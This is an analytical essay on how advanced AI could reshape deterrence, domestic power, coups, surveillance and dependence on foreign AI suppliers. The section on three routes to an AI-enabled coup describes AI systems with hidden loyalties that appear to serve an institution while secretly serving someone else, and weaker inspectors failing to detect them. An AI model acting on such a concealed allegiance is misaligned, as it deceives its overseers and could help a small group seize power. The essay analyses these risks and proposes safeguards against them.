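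A state can only threaten to sabotage an AI project it can detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. Satellites can see a new data centre, but not a better algorithm. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make an AI race dangerous with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair reply, but it means MAIM works best once rivals have agreed to the openness it is supposed to bring about.

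Another dispute concerns the threshold for acting. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable line to cross. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. MAIM's proponents prefer to draw the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. But a company can automate its research gradually, so rivals may never see a clear moment to object. Critics also worry that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. They add that vague lines can deter, noting that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks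 would bring a nuclear response and that nobody has tested the limit.

Escalation is a more serious problem. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. If China fired missiles at an American data centre, the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND assessment of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state which gives up its AI project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and answer that the threat would still make a racing state spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods, and that small acts of sabotage would warn it before larger ones.

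Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25 per cent chance of slowing AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three of his own guesses: a 70 per cent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it then acts, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. The first guess depends on nuclear deterrence, because China would have much less reason to risk a war over data centres if it trusted its missiles to protect it even from a superintelligent opponent.

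That may be why some RAND researchers would rather make losing the race less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI systems and industries more resilient, an approach inspired by developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait to see what the rival does.

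### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has already held a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon. It tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. In those four years the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or force it to abandon its bomb programme. Communists seized full power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 with Soviet support, and when Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that summer, President Truman supplied the city by air.

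Winter-Levy attributes this restraint to ethics and politics. American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and didn't want to be the aggressors in another war. But the monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, and would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. American restraint is less reassuring than if the United States had turned down an easy victory, because it might have found this war very hard to finish.

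American intelligence also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. It thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by the middle of 1953, about four years later than it did. Leaders who believe they have plenty of time feel less pressure to use an advantage. A state that could see its AI lead shrinking might feel more pressure to use it.

A country leading in AI would start from a worse position than Truman did in one respect, because its main rivals already have nuclear weapons. But a large AI lead could be easier to use than the American nuclear monopoly was. Using atomic bombs against Soviet cities would have killed enormous numbers of civilians, and the bombs could not have helped the United States govern the territory afterward. AI might let a country disable an enemy's weapons with far fewer deaths, and then supply the forces to occupy the enemy's territory. It could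 also help the leading country develop new weapons and so stay ahead for longer.

Truman's army also depended on people who were tired of war. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers in Manila and other cities overseas protested because the army was taking too long to send them home, and their families pressured Congress. By the middle of 1947 the army had shrunk to under a million soldiers. If Truman had wanted to dominate the Soviet Union, he would have had to persuade millions of Americans to go back and fight.

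## Would rulers with advanced AI still need their people?

Like Truman's soldiers in 1946, the people a ruler depends on at home can refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 several thousand right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian official, as chancellor of Germany. The army would not fire on them, and the elected government fled. But senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike cut off Berlin's transport, water and electricity. Kapp gave up within five days. He might not have needed the officials or the strikers if he had had AI advanced enough to do their work.

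In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and protest, and partly because states cannot run without their work. They suspect that this dependence matters more than voting does, and that people underrate it because nobody has seen a state without it. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on the rise of democracy, von Knebel warns that automation could end elites' need for ordinary people as soldiers and educated workers, though he admits that democracy is too recent to provide much data.

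### Soldiers

Soldiers can refuse to fight, or to fire on their fellow citizens. When Soviet hardliners tried to depose Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A plotter may need few troops, however. In AXRP's 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters mainly have to persuade each unit that the others have already joined them. They take over radio stations to do this, and if nobody contradicts their announcement, even soldiers who dislike the plotters may obey.

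A ruler could therefore stop depending on soldiers long before machines replaced the whole army. Davidson thinks a tenth of the military's AI systems might be enough, if they obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. But that tenth would have to do soldiers' work on the ground, and a drone that can bomb a convoy can't search a ministry or guard a prisoner. For now, drones also need people to repair, fuel and load them, and a mechanic can stop a drone by disabling it just as effectively as a pilot can by refusing to fly it.

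Much would also depend on whom the machines obeyed. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, but that it might currently be legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

Empires have often recruited police from a different ethnic group than the people they policed, so that the police would be more willing to use violence. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an internet forum, suggests that autonomous weapons could have the same effect on a much larger scale. One reader objected that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or expel everybody nearby. Another replied that a government that relied on mines and robots would need much less popular consent than governments do now. The objection is strongest if a ruler needs people to run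 a modern economy and so can't expel them, but it offers little reassurance if he doesn't need them.

Privately owned guns are unlikely to make up for the loss of soldiers who can refuse orders. Across countries, von Knebel finds little relationship between an armed population and democracy. Libyans owned about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but rebels needed NATO's air power to overthrow Gaddafi in 2011. Cheap autonomous drones might give future rebels a better chance, though terrorists could use them too.

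### Officials

Officials can delay an order, leak it or refuse to carry it out. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and then his deputy resigned instead, and a third official carried out the order. The resignations caused such outrage that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office the next year. If an AI system had carried out the order at once, there would have been no resignations to cause that outrage.

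Governments also leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that cheap AI labour would make it easier for a leader to enforce the law selectively. A tax agency that can examine only one return in a hundred could, with enough AI inspectors, audit every opposition donor every year, and each audit might look lawful.

AI could also correct an old weakness of autocracies. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy well from Moscow, but von Knebel thinks AI may soon let a central government process far more. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI's help to understand or challenge those laws.

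Most official work happens at a desk, so officials could lose their power to refuse before soldiers do. AI would first have to handle whole cases, including the difficult ones that now go to experienced staff. The ruler would also have to abolish or ignore rules that require a human decision, such as a judge's signature on a search warrant. Automating a pensions office would do little to free a ruler from constraints. Forethought worries more about institutions whose job is to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

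### Workers

A strike works only if the country can't manage without the strikers. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society refused to cooperate with it. He thinks a government with powerful enough AI could replace the people who refused.

Ruling without people's labor would take robots as well as software. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But even at that price, robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Until then, automation could make some workers more powerful, because the tasks that AI can't do limit economic growth and give the people who do them bargaining power. If AI does everything in a port except repair the cranes, the crane mechanics can close the port by themselves.

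Von Knebel notes that countries compete fiercely for AI engineers. But engineers are few, so a government can buy them off more easily than it could millions of people, and it can pay them well without educating everyone else. Rivalry between countries used to give rulers a reason to build schools for the whole population. That reason becomes much weaker if rivals compete mainly through machines.

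### Taxpayers

Governments need people to earn incomes and to pay most taxes without being forced, because taxpayers can hide their income, move abroad or refuse to pay. About 60 per cent of American output pays for labour, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI did most of the work, that money would go to the owners of the AI, and governments would tax them instead.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) suggest looking at how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. They would take a share similar to oil's in Norway or Saudi Arabia as a sign that the government was ceasing to depend on its people. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022 in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

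The ruler would still need someone to pay taxes. If a handful of AI companies paid most of them, those companies might bargain for influence, as medieval merchants did, but only for themselves. A ruler could try to prevent this by keeping the companies dependent on him. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) describes a possible example in China, where the government promotes AI firms that share Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. The owners of the favoured firms could become a new base of support for Xi and make him less dependent on older party elites. Kaire says nobody knows yet how far this will go.

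Citizens could still vote for a share of the profits, but the owners of AI would have more reason to resist. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites accept democracy when they fear a revolt more than they fear redistribution. In an automated economy, many more people might depend on welfare payments and vote for high taxes on the owners, while machines might make a revolt less dangerous to those owners. Von Knebel describes a vicious circle in which inequality makes elites fight harder against redistribution, and their success makes inequality worse.

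### How good is the comparison with oil states?

The "intelligence curse" is named after the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government that sells oil gains little revenue from better schools. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will have a stronger effect than oil because it will not run out, will keep improving, and could replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still have to employ.

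Researchers disagree about how real the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that countries did not become less democratic over the long run as they relied more on oil. Their critics replied that the curse began only around 1980, after governments in developing countries had taken control of oil income that used to go to foreign companies. If the critics are right, the effect depends on who collects the money, and privately owned AI might do less damage to democracy than government-owned AI.

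Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found oil, and it has saved over $300,000 per person from its oil income. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. By that standard, the United States would start in a better position than China. But Norway's government still raised most of its revenue from other sources and needed Norwegians to do nearly every job, so its success is weak evidence about a country where AI does most of the work.

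Oil-rich autocracies also differ greatly from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Under Sultan Qaboos, Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil wealth.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) attributes the difference to the fear of revolution. It compares oil states where an organised mass movement was trying to take over the central government with oil states that faced no such threat. In the 15 years after the threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states, and access to health care and education was more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements brought no clear benefit,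 and neither did threats to governments without oil, which had less money to spend on winning people over.

A ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may still pay for their schools if he fears a revolt. Oman's ruler feared one partly because the rebels had bases and support in neighbouring South Yemen. If a state had a commanding AI lead, its neighbours might not dare to help rebels in this way. Omanis also received welfare but no say in government. Drago and Laine think a ruler could withdraw such benefits once he felt safe, though Eibl and Hertog expect this to be difficult because cuts would give his opponents a cause to organise around.

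### Can surveillance detect a revolt in advance?

Drago and Laine expect AI to let governments spot nearly all serious threats to their power. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that this is mathematically impossible because real plotters are so rare.

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are plotting against the government. A surveillance system catches 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those it flags will be plotters. The government can adjust the threshold, which is how suspicious someone must look before the system flags them. The table adds invented figures for a higher and a lower threshold.

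| Threshold | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 500 | about 10,000 | 5% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 990 | 10 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A high threshold lets half the plotters go free, while a low one leaves the police with a million innocent people to investigate, many of whom will resent it. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments tend to swing between too much control and too little. Their main example is China's covid health codes, which turned red when the system flagged someone as possibly infected. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anger at covid controls led to protests in several cities that November, and in December the government lifted many of the restrictions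 while detaining some of the protesters. The example is imperfect because the codes were designed to find infections, not plotters, but it shows how arbitrary automated controls can provoke the unrest that a government fears.

People also learn to avoid surveillance. They use coded language or leave their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes less accurate. Local officials have an incentive to distort the data because their superiors judge them by it.

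Better technology would help more than Anastasopoulos and Lian allow when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. If a second, independent test of the same quality examined everyone the system had flagged, it would flag 810 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. The two tests would probably share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, AI analysts could read every suspect's messages, which would take a human police force far too long.

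False alarms do not deter every ruler, either. Stalin's police arrested about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938, roughly 1 per cent of the Soviet population and about the same share as in the middle row of the table. Most were innocent, and Stalin stayed in power until he died.

Evidence from China also suggests that even imperfect surveillance is useful. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared unrest in different parts of the country with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. Local governments bought more after unrest, and weather that usually encourages protest then led to less protest in the places that had bought more. The companies that won the contracts then produced more software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Political control helped Chinese companies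 to innovate in this industry, although Marshal Ogarkov had doubted that the Soviet Union could master computers without a political revolution.

These findings concern local unrest and facial recognition. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI is good at recognising people the police already suspect, and doubt only that it can pick out unknown plotters from a whole population. Iran had installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but they did not prevent enormous protests in January 2026. The government survived through extreme violence, which still required people willing to shoot.

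### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

Forethought identifies three risk factors for a coup that relies on AI: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

A loyal AI workforce would replace the people who might refuse an order. Such a workforce could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army that fears a foreign rival buys robots in a hurry. The robots' developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which should take priority, and nobody notices the problem until the head of state gives an illegal order.

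An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially if AI had already replaced the employees who might have noticed. In 2025, Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to detect. Detection methods should improve too, but inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect.

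Exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's could help a group take power even if the army and government hardly used AI. The group could use it to get better advice on political strategy and law, break into military computers, or design new weapons in secret. The group's advantage would be much smaller if opponents had systems of similar quality.

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by soldiers, politicians and other elites between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so the record is little reassurance about an army of machines. But all three risk factors require AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and the two that concern loyalty also require governments or armies to rely heavily on it.

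### Sudden takeover and slow erosion

Davidson distinguishes a military coup, which can be over in a day, from an executive coup, in which a head of state who came to office legally removes one check after another, for example by filling the courts with supporters. He cites Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades and was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. There is no clear date on which its democracy ended. Leaders who take power this way need a broad coalition of supporters and have to justify each step to them. If AI could carry out their policies, they could do without the supporters who objected.

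Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which nobody has to seize power. Companies and ministries replace people one at a time because machines are cheaper or better. Public services may improve and crime may fall. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI advice, and citizens lose leverage as the state needs less from them. Eventually, even the rulers may lose control.

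Unlike a coup, a slow erosion of people's influence has no leaders whom a government can arrest, but it leaves people time to react while they still have jobs, savings and votes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. People who are losing their jobs might well interrupt that progress by electing governments that slow automation down. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to prevent this, and expect countries that slow automation to fall behind their rivals.

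American men kept the vote after the draft ended, but the government still needed them as workers and taxpayers. If it stopped needing them for anything, only the law and other people's respect for the law would protect their vote.

### Which would come first?

A national lead in AI could free a ruler already in office from depending on the people. But a secure lead would also remove one of the main pressures to automate. Kulveit and colleagues and Forethought both expect military competition to push governments into replacing people with AI. Drago and Laine add that a country could fall behind if it taxed its AI companies to support its citizens. A government with no serious rival could choose to keep human soldiers and fund generous welfare, though its citizens might have little influence over that choice.

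In the past, rivalry between states made rulers bargain with the people they needed, but an AI race could lead rulers to replace those people. Governments would have the strongest reason to automate their armies during the race, and the best excuse for doing so in secret. The automated forces might therefore already be in place by the time one country had secured its lead.

A domestic takeover could also come first, and make it easier to keep advanced AI from spreading to other countries. In a democracy, AI companies would lobby against export bans that cost them money, and voters might object to higher prices. A small group that controlled the government and its AI could ignore these objections. Forethought warns that a successful coup in the leading country could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world.

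But the country might lose its AI lead after a takeover. After coming to power in 1933, the Nazis drove out many of Germany's best physicists, some of whom later helped the United States build the atomic bomb. AI researchers could leave too, and allies could stop supplying chips or the machines that make them. The new rulers could survive these losses only if AI already did most of the research and the country could make its own chips. A coup before then would therefore be more likely to help foreign rivals than to produce a dominant state.

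The same policy could produce both a national lead and a takeover. A government that wanted to stay ahead might merge its country's AI companies into one secret project. Forethought thinks this could give the country a lead of many years, but considers a coup significantly more likely when only one project develops the most advanced AI. Secrecy would slow the spread of AI to other countries, but it would also keep the best systems away from the legislature, the courts and the public.

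### Could AI strengthen oversight?

Cheap AI labour could help the people who keep watch on a ruler as well as the ruler. A legislative committee with a dozen staff can't read every contract a defence ministry signs, but an AI system could read them all and pick out the strange ones for a person to examine. False alarms would matter much less here than in police work, because they would only lead someone to check an honest contract.

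AI systems could also make it harder to hide an illegal order, which a general can now give in a private conversation, because they can record every instruction they receive. Forethought recommends that AI companies keep and review such records, since some kinds of misuse become visible only over many sessions. It also recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Human soldiers have often obeyed illegal orders, so machines that reliably refused them might restrain a ruler better. But somebody would have to decide what the machines should do when a president and a court disagreed about the law, and generals may not want weapons that can refuse an order.

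Overseers would also need access to good AI and to the records. An inspector whose AI is a year out of date may not be able to tell what a newer system is hiding. A committee can't examine records that the executive refuses to hand over, and in a country racing for an AI lead, the executive can call almost any record a military secret.

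## What would happen to government in the states that fall behind?

A country that falls behind in AI still faces the outside checks that the leading country loses, and the foreign government that controls its supply of AI may become a new one. Gunitsky and Boix found that dominant powers have often reshaped politics in weaker states through force, money and example. Foreign AI could make a state's public services depend on another government's decisions, and give that government leverage over the state. Foreign AI could also strengthen or weaken the local ruler, depending on what the supplier provides and what it asks for in return.

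### What a supplier can switch off

A country that rents a foreign AI model can lose access to it within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including the company's foreign staff, from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. American export controls had until then focused on the chips and tools behind AI, not on access to the models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

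Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world's best AI model* suggests that the administration was using export controls as a convenient weapon against Anthropic after months of quarrelling with the company, so foreigners may not have been the real target. Few foreign agencies can have depended on Fable 5, which was only days old. But if a tax office had relied on it for years, the office would have lost access the same evening.

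Chips give a country more time because the ones it already owns keep working, but it needs the supplier's permission to buy the next generation. Open models it has downloaded are even safer.

Hosting a patron's data centres also makes a country a target. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in March 2026. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

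### How the UAE got its chips

The UAE has broader access to American AI chips than any other Gulf state, and it made concessions to get it. American officials had long feared that chips sent there would end up in China. In 2023 the head of G42, the country's main AI company, said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42 and lobbied two American administrations for chips.

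He succeeded during the American war with Iran in 2026. The UAE carried out dozens of air strikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. On 10 July the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as close allies, and let G42 and its cloud company Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the department cited the UAE's part in the war as one of its reasons.

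The permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the two companies become American or the department renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a condition and don't know how seriously to take it. To count as American, G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell most of its shares to Americans. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan such a sale, but June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that they are more likely to try to keep the status without restructuring.

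The UAE also had influence over the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, say it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls. The UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In January 2025 Tahnoon and others had also agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

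The published terms cover war, trade and ownership, but not how the ruling families govern the UAE, where political parties are illegal. The chips went to a company that the president's brother controls, so the deal probably strengthened the ruling family at home. But if Americans came to own most of G42, the family would lose some of its control over the country's most important AI company.

### What a patron may demand

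Patrons sometimes care how their clients govern, and they can push them toward democracy or away from it. The United States accepted Chun Doo-hwan's seizure of power in South Korea in 1979 and 1980 because it wanted a stable ally against the North. When huge protests broke out in June 1987, President Ronald Reagan sent Chun a letter urging restraint, and the American ambassador warned against martial law. Ten days later the government conceded direct presidential elections. The protesters deserve most of the credit, but Chun depended on American troops and trade and could not easily ignore the advice. A government that depended on American AI might find such advice similarly hard to ignore.

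Companies can set conditions too, but a supplier's refusal restrains a government only if no other supplier will take its place. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

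### Who buys surveillance AI?

For surveillance AI, the alternative supplier is often Chinese. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly for facial recognition. The researchers started with a bibliography from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, then searched company websites and news reports. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

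The researchers then compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots, to account for China's general success as an exporter. After also allowing for the buyer's wealth, they found that Chinese firms were about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. They found no such bias in American sales.

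Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more in response to it. This suggests that some governments buy the technology to control protest, although the estimate is only about twice its standard error, near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

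The evidence that these purchases change politics is much weaker. Election quality also declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more from China during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused the decline, because a government tightening its control may buy the technology and weaken elections at the same time. Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain.

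Of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine. So the study does not show that surveillance AI keeps rulers in power, though it gives good evidence about who buys it and when. An announced deal also doesn't prove that the buyer used the system.

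Imported surveillance systems can also make a ruler vulnerable to the supplier, because they may give a foreign government a way to spy on him. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union denied it.

### Can a country build its own AI?

AI sovereignty is the extent to which a country independently controls the AI it uses. *AI Sovereignty* proposes measuring it partly by the share of a country's AI computing power that is its own and partly by the share of leading models that the country built.

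The first measure, the share of its computing power that a country owns, can mislead. If a country owns 2 zettaFLOPS and rents 8 from abroad, its sovereignty by this measure is 20 per cent. If it rents another 10, its computing power doubles but its sovereignty falls to 10 per cent. If the foreign suppliers then cut it off, its sovereignty rises to 100 per cent even though it has lost nine-tenths of its computing power.

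The model is a diagram of causes and effects. A shortage of chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers limits how far a country's AI can grow. Governments respond by investing, but some shortages take longer to fix than others, so a country may have plenty of chips and still wait years for power stations. Foreign models, data centres and engineers can help a country's AI grow beyond what its own resources allow. Rivals can try to cut off any of these resources through sanctions, hacking or missiles. The model is preliminary, and nobody has yet turned it into a simulation. It is useful as a list of what a government might try, but it makes no tested predictions.

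A government that wants its own AI may have to bargain with engineers, investors and electricity companies, but it has little reason to offer anyone else anything. Ordinary people could still delay the work by objecting to data centres that use their water or raise their electricity bills.

### How a ten-year delay becomes a fivefold gap

Poorer countries may have to wait for AI's economic benefits even if no government withholds them. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note for the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving, models how much these countries would lose by waiting.

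In the model, a firm replaces a worker once a machine can do the task more cheaply. In poor countries labour is cheaper, and machines cost more to run because loans are expensive, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce. So as machines get cheaper everywhere, firms in poor countries switch later. If the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times as high as in rich countries, and machine costs halve every three years, they switch about ten years later.

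In the model, a developing country gets the benefits of AI either at once or after a delay. The boost to growth builds up in the same way in both cases, but it starts later with the delay. The ratio between the two incomes therefore widens until both cases have the full boost. From then on, income without the delay is e^(B × D) times income with it, where B is the extra annual growth that AI eventually brings and D is the delay in years.

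The central scenario assumes that the leading economies, including China, automate every task within 15 years, which raises their growth from 2 to 18 per cent a year. B is therefore 0.16. With a ten-year delay, the ratio is e^1.6, or 4.95. Over 25 years, average income in the developing country would rise from $4,200 to roughly $22,000 with the delay and roughly $108,000 without it. The table shows how the ratio changes under other assumptions.

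| Share of remaining human tasks automated | Growth in the leading economies at the end | Income ratio, 5-year delay | Income ratio, 10-year delay | Income ratio, 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 4.95 | 24.5 |

The assumptions are uncertain. The 18 per cent comes from a numerical example in another economic model. The ten-year delay is based on the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, which reached slow countries six to eight years after fast ones, plus a few years because poor countries also use new technology less intensively. The model leaves out trade, migration and politics, and assumes that poor countries eventually get the whole boost. Latham-Proença calls the central figure "too fragile for a literal bet", but the table shows that even moderately faster growth would make delays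 costly.

Falling behind would not necessarily make a government unpopular. In the central scenario, income still grows by nearly 7 per cent a year on average, though people might resent how much richer foreigners had become. Employers and tax offices would also need human workers for about ten years longer than in the leading countries, so citizens could keep some of the bargaining power that people in those countries had lost. But surveillance software is cheaper than a robot workforce and could arrive much sooner, which would make it easier for rulers to control the workers they still needed.

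### Reform, repression or alliance

Prussia freed its serfs and Japan built schools because their rulers thought they needed more capable subjects to catch up. A government that can catch up by importing chips and models has less reason to make such broad reforms, and may change only what investors care about. In the 2000s, Dubai set up English-language courts for its new financial district so that foreign companies would trust the courts to settle their disputes, but it did not give residents more say in government.

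Repression is most likely where a ruler fears his own people more than foreigners and can find an AI supplier that sets no conditions. A patron's protection may make this worse, because an insecure ruler who no longer fears conquest can go back to blocking innovations that might help his opponents, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

An alliance will often be the quickest response, because buying AI from a friendly power takes less time than building it. Rulers can combine an alliance with either reform or repression. The UAE chose an alliance, but it is a rich monarchy that had useful military help to offer during a war. Poorer governments would have less to offer and might have to accept worse terms.

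The terms on which weaker states get AI would depend partly on how many countries could supply it. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan dam in 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser could turn to the Soviet Union, which agreed to fund it two years later. If one country gained a commanding lead in AI, a government in Nasser's position would have no other source for the best systems. As long as China stays only months behind the United States and publishes many of its models, weaker states have an alternative.

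### What middle powers can do together

Middle powers could share the cost of chips, power stations and data centres. Yasir Atalan, of the American research institute CSIS, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf states need to treat their AI investments as "a shared regional project", though each is now building its own.

A patron can discourage such cooperation by favouring one country at a time. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* points out that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the UAE's new export status. The UAE might have to risk that privilege to bargain jointly with its neighbours.

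European countries have built a shared alternative to an American service before. They began planning the Galileo satellite navigation system in the 1990s, partly because the American military controlled GPS, and it started offering services in 2016. Galileo gave them independence from GPS, but an AI project that took as long might be obsolete before it was finished. It would be quicker to run open models on jointly owned chips. No foreign government could switch these models off, though they would be months behind the best ones.

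Some middle powers also make things that the leading country needs. The Netherlands supplies chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them. Together they could threaten to withhold these supplies, but all three rely on American military protection, and their influence would shrink if the United States learned to make these products itself.

The Gulf states are trying to gain influence through investment. Emirati and Qatari funds have bought stakes in leading American AI companies, and Core42 is building data centres in the United States. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, argues that such investment will give the Gulf autonomy over time. But assets held abroad also give the host government leverage, because it can freeze them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia invaded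 Ukraine in 2022.

Middle powers that cooperate could also protect their citizens by agreeing to limit one another's use of AI. The European Union already restricts how police in its member states use live facial recognition. Gulf monarchies that shared an AI system would have little reason to impose such limits on one another.

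## What could restrain a leading state?

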